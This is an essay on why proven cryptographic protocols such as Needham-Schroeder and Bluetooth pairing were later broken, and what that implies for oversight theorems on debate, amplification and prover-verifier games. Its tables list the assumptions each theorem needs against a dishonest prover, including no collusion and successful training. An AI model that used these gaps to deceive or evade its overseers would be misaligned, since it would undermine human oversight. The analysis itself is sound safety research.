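# Why proven security protocols were later broken, and what this means for proofs about AI oversight

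## What a security proof promises and how a proven protocol can still be broken

A cryptographic protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that lets two or more parties do something securely over a network they don't control. When someone buys a book online, their computer and the shop's run a protocol, usually TLS, that confirms the shop's identity and keeps eavesdroppers from reading the card number. A security proof shows that, under stated assumptions, no adversary of a stated kind can break a protocol. Cryptographers have written such proofs since the early 1980s, and attackers have since broken a good number of the proven protocols. Usually the mathematics was correct, but there was a model mismatch, meaning that the theorem's assumptions differed from the conditions in which people used the protocol.

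Since 2018 researchers have proved theorems of the same kind about AI oversight, which means checking the work of an AI system more capable than its checker. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. In amplification, copies of a model answer the parts of a hard question, and a new model is trained on the result. In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to convince a weaker checking model, which learns not to be fooled. Each theorem concerns a strong party that may be dishonest and a weak party that has to detect the dishonesty, and each depends on a list of assumptions. Cryptographers have about forty years of experience with how similar guarantees fail.

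### The four parts of a security proof

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into four parts. The first is an exact description of the protocol, including how the parties choose parameters and generate keys and what each of them must check. The second is a definition of security, which fixes the adversary's goal. For example, the adversary might try to guess correctly, with probability noticeably better than one half, which of two messages someone has encrypted. The definition also includes the adversary model, which lists what an attacker can see, send, compute and corrupt. The third part is the assumptions, for instance that nobody can factor large integers quickly. The fourth is the proof itself, normally a reduction, which turns any attack on the protocol into a solution of a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

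A reduction starts by assuming that someone has a working attack, then uses that attack as a subroutine to factor large integers. Nobody thinks that this can be done, so there is no such attack. The theorem shows only that the protocol is secure if factoring is hard. Damgård points out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that an argument of this form "does not actually prove security", because nobody knows how to prove that any of the underlying problems is hard in the required sense.

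A security proof's strength also depends on how closely it links breaking the protocol to solving the hard problem. In Damgård's account, a reduction shows that an attack taking time T yields a solution of the hard problem in time f(T). Suppose the best way to solve the problem takes 2^80 steps. If f(T) is about T, an attacker also needs about 2^80 steps. If f(T) is T², the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs 2^40 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The protocol may be much stronger than the proof shows.

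A worked case comes from Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*. A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender attaches to a message, so that a receiver who shares a secret key can check where the message came from. One standard method, CBC-MAC, computes the tag with a block cipher, a function that scrambles blocks of n bits under the key. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway considered an attacker who sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, and then forges a tag for a new message with probability p. Their reduction converts this attacker into one who can tell the block cipher from a random scrambling, with an advantage over guessing of at least

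p − 2m²q² / 2ⁿ.

For the cipher AES, n is 128. With a billion messages of one kilobyte each, m is 64 and the subtracted term is about 2^-55. An attacker's chance of forgery is therefore at most about 2^-55 more than the insecurity of AES.

That result is useful, but every clause in it is a condition. It depends on the insecurity of AES, which nobody has proved to be small. It also covers only messages of equal length, and Rogaway notes that CBC-MAC doesn't work when lengths vary. A programmer who overlooks that condition ends up with an insecure system despite the proof. Koblitz and Menezes have such conditions in mind when they call the meaning of "proof" in cryptography "conditional and contingent".

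### Provers and verifiers

The AI oversight theorems draw on a related idea, the interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker, trusted verifier questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol needs both completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover can rarely get a false claim accepted.

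Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin, swaps them if it lands heads, and shows them again. The prover must say whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he always knows, so completeness is perfect. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and he passes a round with probability one half. Over 20 rounds, with a fresh toss each time, he passes every round with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

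Real provers make mistakes. If an honest prover misjudges one round in a hundred, he gets through all 20 only 82% of the time. If the verifier allows up to two wrong answers, the honest prover succeeds 99.9% of the time, but the guesser's chance rises to 211 in 1,048,576, about one in 5,000. Allowing more wrong answers improves completeness but weakens soundness, so the verifier has to decide how much of each she wants.

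If a mirror hangs on the wall behind the verifier, the prover sees every swap and passes every round, even though both balls are red. The arithmetic is still correct, but the adversary model did not include a mirror.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

A mirror of this sort hung behind a well-known protocol for 17 years. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, wanted two parties on a network to be able to confirm each other's identity. One of their protocols uses public-key encryption, in which each party has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to that party, and a secret key, which alone can decrypt it. It also uses nonces, random numbers that a party generates for a single run of the protocol. Four of its seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. The other three do the work. Alice (A) wants to talk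 to Bob (B), and {X}Kb stands for X encrypted with Bob's public key:

```
1.  A → B :  {Na, A}Kb
2.  B → A :  {Na, Nb}Ka
3.  A → B :  {Nb}Kb
```

Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh nonce, Na, encrypted under his key. Only Bob can decrypt this, so when Na comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is at the other end. Message 2 is encrypted under Alice's key and also contains Bob's own nonce, Nb. Only Alice can decrypt it, so when Nb comes back in message 3, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. Each now has two secret numbers to use in authenticating later messages.

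Needham and Schroeder explicitly assumed an intruder who can place a computer on every communication path, and so can copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They also said they were serving "principals that choose to communicate securely", a principal being any person or machine that takes part. They ended by warning that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors", and asked for techniques to verify them.

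Needham helped to supply one in *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989), which gives a logic for deriving what each party is entitled to believe after each message. The analyst first rewrites the messages as statements. Message 2 becomes "Alice and Bob share the secret Nb", with Na attached as proof of who is speaking. Message 3 becomes "Alice and Bob share the secret Na, and Bob believes that they share the secret Nb", with Nb attached. The analyst then writes down what the parties believe at the start. For example, Alice believes that Na is fresh and that only she and Bob know it, and Bob believes the same of Nb.

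Two rules carry most of the derivation:

- If P believes that Y is a secret between P and Q, and P sees X with Y attached, then P may believe that Q once said X.
- If P also believes that X is fresh, then P may believe that Q still believes X.

Under these rules, Alice may believe that Bob made the statement in message 2, because it has Na attached and she believes that only Bob shares Na with her. She may also believe that Bob believes it now, because Na is fresh and so the whole message is fresh. Bob can apply the same two steps to message 3 to infer what Alice believes. At the end, each party believes that the other regards a nonce as their shared secret, which is what the designers wanted. The analysis found a weakness in the four messages to and from the server, because Alice and Bob have no assurance that the public keys they receive are current. It found nothing wrong with the three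 messages above.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found that an intruder could use those three messages to impersonate Alice. Call the intruder Charlie (C), and suppose that he is an ordinary user of the network with a public key of his own. The attack begins when Alice, for whatever reason, opens a session with him. Charlie then runs a second session with Bob, and C(A) marks the places where he poses as Alice:

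```
run 1   A    → C    :  {Na, A}Kc
run 2   C(A) → B    :  {Na, A}Kb
run 2   B    → C(A) :  {Na, Nb}Ka
run 1   C    → A    :  {Na, Nb}Ka
run 1   A    → C    :  {Nb}Kc
run 2   C(A) → B    :  {Nb}Kb
```

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, as he is entitled to, and encrypts the contents again for Bob. Bob sees a greeting from Alice and replies with his nonce, Nb, encrypted under Alice's key. Charlie can't read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice unchanged. It has exactly the form she expects from Charlie, so she decrypts it, takes Nb to be his nonce, and returns it encrypted under his key. Charlie now has Nb and sends it to Bob, who concludes that Alice has just proved her presence. Alice has followed the protocol correctly throughout. Charlie also holds both nonces, so he can keep authenticating messages in her name. Lowe notes that if Bob is a bank, one such message could request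 a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

Nobody broke any encryption. Two years earlier, Simmons had called this kind of event a "protocol failure" in *Cryptanalysis and Protocol Failures*, meaning that an attacker completely subverts a protocol without weakening the underlying cipher.

Lowe's repair adds one field. Bob puts his own name into message 2:

```
2'. B → A :  {Na, Nb, B}Ka
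```

If Charlie forwards this to Alice, she finds Bob's name where she expects Charlie's, and stops.

### Why the analysis missed it

The logic did not cover someone like Charlie. Burrows and his co-authors allowed for hostile intruders from outside the group of users, but Lowe's intruder is a member of the group. The introduction to Burrows's paper states that there is "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal".

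The exclusion matters because Bob starts from the assumption that only he and Alice know Nb, which is false by the end of Lowe's attack. Every later step of the derivation is valid but depends on that assumption. Rewriting the messages in the logic also hides a second gap. The logic treats message 2 as a statement about Alice and Bob, but the actual message contains two random numbers and no mention of Bob, so Alice can read it as coming from Charlie. Lowe's extra field adds the mention of Bob that the analysts had already read into the message.

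Dishonest users were already a known threat at the time. Dolev and Yao (1983) had described an attacker who takes part in a protocol under his own name, and had proved a protocol secure against him. In the journal version of their paper, Burrows and colleagues even describe an attack on another protocol, X.509, in which an intruder gets Alice to open a session with him and uses her reply to deceive Bob. They propose adding Bob's name to the last message. This attack and repair are nearly the same as Lowe's for the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which appears two pages earlier in their paper. But they found the X.509 flaw because their logic exposed a timestamp that nobody was required to check. Applying the logic to the Needham-Schroeder messages produced no similar clue to Lowe's attack.

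Lowe's follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, calls the proof "incorrect". Needham disagreed. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack, since it relies on Alice opening a session with a criminal and the 1978 paper had intended the protocol only for those who choose to communicate securely. Paulson sides with Needham, arguing that the protocol met its own stated criteria and that almost nobody seems to have noticed what they were.

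Needham has the stronger argument about the theorem, but it doesn't help anyone who runs the protocol on an open network, where anyone can get an account. Both papers disclosed the restriction, but this didn't protect anyone.

The repaired protocol also has a security proof, with its own conditions. Lowe used FDR, a model checker, or program that explores every sequence of events in a small model of a system. He gave the intruder an identity and a key. FDR found the attack on the original protocol and none on the repaired one, in a system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in one run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. He noted that his proof assumes the intruder can't cut an encrypted message into usable pieces, and that cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, can make this possible.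 More than a decade later, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) replaced the idealised encryption with real encryption schemes and proved the repaired protocol secure against arbitrary active attacks, provided that the schemes meet standard definitions of security.

### Five kinds of failure

Breaks of proven protocols fall into five kinds. Most correspond to a part of the proof, but composition (using a protocol several times, alongside others, or inside a larger system) has its own heading.

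| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The attacker does something that the adversary model leaves out. | Add that ability to the model, change nothing else, and the theorem becomes false. |
| Unrealistic assumption | An honest party, an ideal component or a hard problem falls short of its description in the theorem. | The attacker uses only listed abilities, and the attack stops once the party, component or problem matches its description. |
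| Composition | Other runs or other protocols give the attacker something that one run would not. | The attack stops when the protocol runs once, with nothing else around it. |
| Mistake in the definition or proof | The definition omits part of what users need, or the argument contains an error. | The attack works inside the theorem's own model, with every assumption true. |
| Departing implementation | People run something other than the protocol in the theorem. | The attack stops when the running version matches the theorem's protocol step for step. |

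Lowe's attack uses an ability missing from the proof's model of the adversary. The guarantee fails if the intruder, Charlie, has an account and a key. The logic assumed that all participants were trustworthy, but a participant who cheats is part of the adversary, so the attack doesn't belong under unrealistic assumptions about honest parties. That category covers parties who mean well but can't do what the theorem requires. The attack doesn't belong under composition either, even though it needs two runs at once, because the extra run is harmless unless Charlie has an identity under which Alice might contact him.

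It can be hard to tell whether a proof was mistaken or an implementation departed from what was proven, as happened with Bluetooth. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point (x, y) on an elliptic curve, and both use these points to compute a secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match. Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for this procedure in 2009. Nine years later, as Koblitz and Menezes recount, Biham and Neumann broke every implementation. Their attacker sits between the devices and replaces the y-coordinate of each point with zero. The six-digit numbers depend only on the x-coordinates, so they still match. With probability one quarter, both devices end up with the key zero, which the attacker knows.

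Lindell's proof treated each point as a single abstract object and used all of it to compute the six-digit number. In that version, the two displays would differ with probability 0.999999 and the owner would notice. The attack therefore fails against the protocol in the theorem but works against the one used in people's headphones. By the test in the table, this is a departing implementation, even though the proof departed from the product, because the owner is vulnerable either way.

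Paulson verified a protocol that could authenticate any number of parties to one another. Its designers had used exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits, instead of encryption to get around American export controls. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or and thought this feature "rather silly", so he left it out and verified what he regarded as the real protocol. In the exclusive-or version, any participant who cheats can obtain every session key distributed in the run.

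A break can also belong to two kinds at once. *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs* (Backes and Schunter, 2006) describes a protocol for a shopping agent, a program that travels from shop to shop collecting offers for its owner. Each shop encrypts its offer for the owner and signs it together with the name of the next shop and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous shop's entry. This links the entries in a chain, which is meant to prevent any shop from altering an earlier offer without the owner noticing. One researcher used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove this property against an attacker who could take messages apart and build new ones only according to a fixed list of rules.

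Another paper later described an attack that always succeeds. A dishonest shop takes an earlier version of the chain, attaches it to its own agent, and sends that agent to the next shops. They sign new offers on terms that suit the dishonest shop. If the dishonest shop doesn't like the results, it can send another agent. Once satisfied, it pastes the new entries into the owner's chain, where every signature passes verification.

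The list of the attacker's abilities had no rule for launching an agent and using it to collect honest shops' signatures. Backes and Schunter attribute the failure to this missing ability. They blame the model rather than the person who did the proof, and they expect that a suitable extra rule would have exposed the flaw. But the attack is also a failure of composition, because the missing ability consists of running the same protocol a second time in parallel. If the shops only ever answered one agent, the attack would not work.

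How people label the flaw affects how they try to repair it. If they call it a missing ability, they will add that ability to the attacker's list and run the proof again, which reveals the flaw but doesn't remove it. People who call it a composition problem will look for a way to tie each signature to a single run. The shops could, for example, sign the identity of the agent they are answering, much as Lowe had Bob put his name in message 2.

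## What has been proved about debate, amplification and prover-verifier games

Looking for such failures in AI oversight requires the exact theorems, because a model mismatch often involves a condition that summaries leave out. The earliest of these theorems is in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit before a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and not for others. Their theorem is about an idealised version of the game, in which an algorithm replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly.

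### Debate and PSPACE

The judge in the theorem runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can do a lot with limited memory because the same memory can be reused. To check whether there are exactly k primes below 2^n, for example, it can test each number in turn, storing only the current number, a running total and the working for the current test. For n = 100, this takes little memory but more than 10^30 steps.

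Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. In symbols, for every problem L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time algorithm H such that

q ∈ L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q ∈ L means that the true answer to question q is yes. One debater, Alice, argues for yes and chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is"), while the other, Bob, argues for no and chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"). The formula means that Alice can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for yes. If the true answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice says.

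For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her previous one. Bob then disputes one half.

| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
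| 2 | 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 14–15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Splitting her total differently would not have saved her, because when two figures add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob can dispute that one. If she had said six and split it honestly, every figure would have been right, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. The judge does four additions and tests one number. For the primes below 2^n, the debate takes n rounds.

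The same halving works for every problem in PSPACE. A computer with S bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has at most 2^S possible states, so it either finishes within 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims it gets from its starting state to "yes" in that time. She writes down the state it reaches halfway, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. After S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by exploring the possible debates one at a time and reusing its memory.

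The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read. Suppose the question comes down to evaluating a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes log₂(size) + 3 bits, or 23 for a circuit of about a million gates. The paper then applies the same method to the judge's own calculations. It proves that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" allows a different judge of polynomial size for each length of question.

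All of this depends on an honest debater who always picks a false claim to dispute. If Bob had disputed the range 0–7 in the first round, where Alice's figure of four is correct, she would have won with a false total. A debate judge needs the honest debater's help to catch a cheat, unlike the colour-blind verifier with the two balls. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) argues that all results of this type guarantee a correct answer when the models play optimally, but not that the judge could verify it. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and don't expect practical machine learning to handle all of PSPACE.

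### Amplification and its idealised limit

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, which Christiano and two co-authors had proposed. In amplification, a human splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer them, and the human combines the answers. Each round of training lets the model help with harder questions.

If this training worked perfectly, the model would answer every question exactly as the human would with the model's help. In symbols,

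M(q) = H^M(q) for every question q,

where H^M(q) is the human's answer to q when the human can consult the model M. Such a model is equivalent to a tree of people in which each person can consult perfect copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Researchers call this imaginary tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

Counting the primes below 16 shows how amplification works. The person at the top asks one copy of themselves to count the primes from 0 to 7 and another to count those from 8 to 15, then adds their answers. Each copy splits its range between two more copies, and four levels down 16 copies each test a single number. The tree contains 31 people, and each does only one addition or one test. The debate about the same question covers one branch of this tree, with five claims instead of 31, and relies on Bob to choose the branch.

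A tree of polynomial depth can solve every problem in PSPACE by evaluating the formula for debate, with each statement written out one bit at a time. A person who reaches ∃ asks one copy what happens if the next bit is 0 and another what happens if it is 1, and answers yes if either copy does. A person who reaches ∀ asks the same questions but answers yes only if both copies do. At the bottom of the tree, a person runs the judge's algorithm. Such a tree can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work through it one branch at a time.

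Hubinger gives another proof, which needs no branching. Each person receives the state of a computer's memory, carries out one step, and passes the new state to a copy of themselves. If the copies answer correctly when k steps remain, they also answer correctly when k + 1 remain, so by induction the first person gets the right answer. If the computer uses polynomial memory, every message is short enough for a person to handle, although the chain may be exponentially long.

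Once the chain can be that long, the tree can go beyond PSPACE to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Hubinger has marked his original figure as out of date. A person can find out what is in memory cell i after t steps by asking copies about cell i and its two neighbours one step earlier, so nobody has to write down the whole memory. The match between amplification and debate therefore depends on limiting the tree's depth.

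These proofs include no dishonest party. Every copy follows the human's plan, and if one gives a wrong answer, the error passes up the tree and no one is assigned to look for it. Irving and colleagues suggest bringing amplification closer to debate by training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers. That would also help where a human can't think of good enough questions.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised an objection that also applies to debate. If no physical machine can solve problems outside polynomial time, and PSPACE contains such problems, then nobody can build the perfectly trained systems in these theorems, and the theorems don't establish that the systems people can build are safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges with unlimited data and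 computing power. That is a fair defence of proving such theorems, but a gap remains between the systems they describe and the ones people can build. Narrowing it requires a theorem about honest debaters with limited computing power.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about debates in which the honest debater must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but not inspect. A debater's query represents an AI model predicting what a person would answer, but the judge's queries require asking an actual person, so the theorems count them.

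A protocol consists of an honest Alice, A, an honest Bob, B, and a judge, V. It decides a problem L if there are constants c > ½ > s such that:

- **Completeness:** if x ∈ L, then for every opponent B′, the judge accepts in the debate between A and B′ with probability at least c.
- **Soundness:** if x ∉ L, then for every opponent A′, the judge accepts in the debate between A′ and B with probability at most s.

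The simplest case assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself. Both debaters need O(T log T) time. The judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a query, and O(1) queries, a number that doesn't grow with the task. A person could therefore help to check a long legal contract by looking at one disputed passage.

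Real people disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treated each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. In the original debate game, a dishonest Alice could choose the outcomes of chance events so that each step looked plausible although the final result was extremely unlikely. The new protocol prevents this by having her state only the probability that the result of each step is 1. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a random number as long as one of them chose at random. The result is 1 if this number is no greater than Alice's stated probability.

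Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute the probability Alice gave. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study with probability ¾. If Bob disputes this, people judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to ¾.

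The theorem for random answers needs a further condition. Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so the final answer must not be too sensitive to them. Let M be the program that carries out the task. M is K-Lipschitz if replacing the oracle O with any other oracle O′ changes the chance of a yes by less than K times the largest change in any single answer:

|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]| for every x.

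For such a task, a protocol exists with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, and its judge makes O(K²) queries regardless of T. Running it several times and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below √T. For some tasks K is as large as T, and the judge would then need more queries than the task has steps.

A constant number of queries can still be large. With K = 1, the judge in the published proof has to check Alice's probability to within 1/600, and the sample size formula, 192 × 150² × ln 100, gives about 20 million human answers about a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the number grows, and a version of the theorem they checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

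Alice also has to write out the whole argument. The theorems cover tasks that a person could check by reading every step, given enough time. In one version Alice thinks of the plan herself, but she must still write a justification of polynomial length. The PSPACE protocol has no such requirement, so a debate about the primes below 2^100 doesn't involve writing down 2^100 tests. Doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than the PSPACE protocol, but its honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that very powerful AI systems may do calculations that have no human-checkable transcript of manageable length, a limitation that later work on prover-estimator debate tries to remove. They also acknowledge that their honest debaters must predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which may be more than AI systems can do.

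### Prover-verifier games

In debate, the designers write the judge's rules. Anil, Zhang and colleagues wanted the verifier to learn its own rules in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The prover sees an input x and sends a message z. The verifier sees both and gives a probability that the answer is yes. Training minimises the verifier's average −log p(correct answer), which rewards it for putting a high probability on the correct answer. It also minimises the prover's average −log p(yes), which rewards the prover for getting a high probability of yes, whether or not yes is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

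The theorems assume that a perfect verifier v* is available to be learned. If f(x) is the true answer, with 1 for yes, this means that

- some prover p satisfies v*(x, p(x)) = f(x) for every x (completeness);
- for every prover p and every x, v*(x, p(x)) = 1 only if f(x) = 1 (soundness).

Anil and colleagues then found that whether the players reach such a protocol at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy, depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

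Suppose the prover commits first, half the inputs are true, and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability near 0 on the false inputs, and the prover's loss on those grows without limit. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of ½ every time, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the prover does best by sending noise.

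Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier in a prover-verifier game commits to its strategy first, before the question is known, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it forms a complete and sound protocol. A verifier with a flawed rule could do better by switching to the rule from such a protocol, because the prover would then respond with valid proofs. Only two of the eight possible orders of play have this property, and the verifier commits first in both. If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover sends nonsense, because neither can improve the result alone. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses a strategy, it can simply adopt the right answer as its strategy and learn nothing about checking.

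Assuming a perfect verifier is restrictive. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) note in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a protocol with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP, those whose solutions a verifier can check in polynomial time. Interactive proofs get much of their power from tolerating a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that once Anil's game allows errors, being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

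They give an example with the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, where odd numbers are the true ones. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8, and accepts 0 with probability 3/8. An honest prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The rules don't allow any prover to send 1 for an even input, so no false claim succeeds more than 5/8 of the time, while true claims always succeed. The protocol is valid, but it isn't an equilibrium, because on input 2 the prover can raise its chance of getting a false claim accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0. They also argue that an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol. Since the losses are averages, a verifier may do best by favouring a common input at the expense of rare ones, which can lead it to accept false claims.

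Their own game lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and uses worst-case losses instead of average ones. Let ε_c be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting any true input, and ε_s its highest chance of accepting any false one. The verifier tries to minimise ε_c + ε_s, and the prover tries to minimise ε_c − ε_s. A proof system is valid if ε_c + ε_s < 1, where ε_s must hold against every possible prover. They prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

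The theorem is about approximate equilibria, and Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerance so that a verifier whose total error is below 1 counts as close enough to optimal. This makes the theorem largely a restatement of the definition of validity in terms of games. The restatement is useful because it gives developers something to train for, but it doesn't make the equilibrium easy to find. Training normally reduces average error on a sample, while the theorem is about the worst input that exists. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a large enough sample can bridge this gap if the problem is regular enough, but they say that the necessary conditions don't always hold.

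### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, keep the verifier out of training altogether. Their motivating example is a student who gets the answer 42 from a language model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average, so it doesn't tell the student whether 42 is right. In their scheme a person writes a verification program V and proves that it is sound. For every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y,

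Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s.

Developers then train a model to give answers and convince V that they are correct. The model is β-self-proving if it succeeds with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution. Since V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, at least β − s of the model's answers are correct. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, that is 94%. More importantly for the student, V will probably reject 42 if it is wrong, no matter how the model was trained or how unusual the question is. A poorly trained model is less useful because V rejects more of its answers.

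The drawback is that somebody has to define the right answer precisely enough to write V and prove it sound, which is possible for algebra but not for most questions about whether an AI system's plan is a good idea. People also make mistakes when they carry out checks, unlike a program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person reviewing the answers of a model that has already been trained.

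### Which provers the guarantees cover

That paper also examines whether each guarantee limits false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use, or only the average error over some set of tasks. Amit's soundness guarantee holds for every prover. The two debate theorems hold for every dishonest debater if the other debater is honest and competent. Verifiers in the games of Anil and of Hammond and Adam-Day resist every prover the game allows, but only if training has reached the right equilibrium. Amplification offers no guarantee against a dishonest model. Among more recent debate protocols, prover-estimator debate has average-case guarantees at a weaker kind of equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives worst-case guarantees for the same class of problems and makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

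Most of the theorems assume that training succeeds. Amit and colleagues prove that one of their training methods converges, but only under conditions, including convexity, that large neural networks don't meet. Anil and colleagues prove convergence for a toy problem in which the input is a single bit. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory, and the last column of the table supports that view.

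| Theorem | Honest party | Computing power | Judge or verifier | Communication between provers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Irving and colleagues | One debater plays perfectly | Unlimited for debaters, polynomial for the judge | An algorithm that never errs | Debaters see each other's statements and don't collude | Reaches optimal play |
| Amplification, Hubinger | Every copy follows the human's plan | Unlimited for the model, polynomial for the human | A human who makes no mistakes on polynomial-time work | Copies exchange only questions and answers | Reaches the lowest possible loss |
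| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | One debater follows the protocol and predicts human judgement accurately | Polynomial for the honest debater, unlimited for the dishonest one | People whose answers have fixed probabilities, with limited effect on the result | Copies under cross-examination can't communicate | Produces a debater that follows the honest strategy |
| Prover-verifier games, Anil and colleagues | A prover exists that can supply valid proofs | Limited for the verifier, not necessarily for the prover | A learned verifier, with a perfect one available to learn | Only one prover | Reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first |
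| Neural interactive proofs, Hammond and Adam-Day | A prover exists that is part of a valid proof system | The prover can solve the problem, the verifier can't do so alone | A learned verifier, scored on its worst case | One prover, or two that can't communicate in an extended version | Reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first |
| Self-proving models, Amit and colleagues | None for soundness; a trained model must often convince the verifier to be useful | Unlimited for the prover, polynomial for the verifier | A fixed program that someone has proved sound | Only one prover | None for soundness; convexity and other conditions for convergence |

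## Attackers with abilities the proof left out

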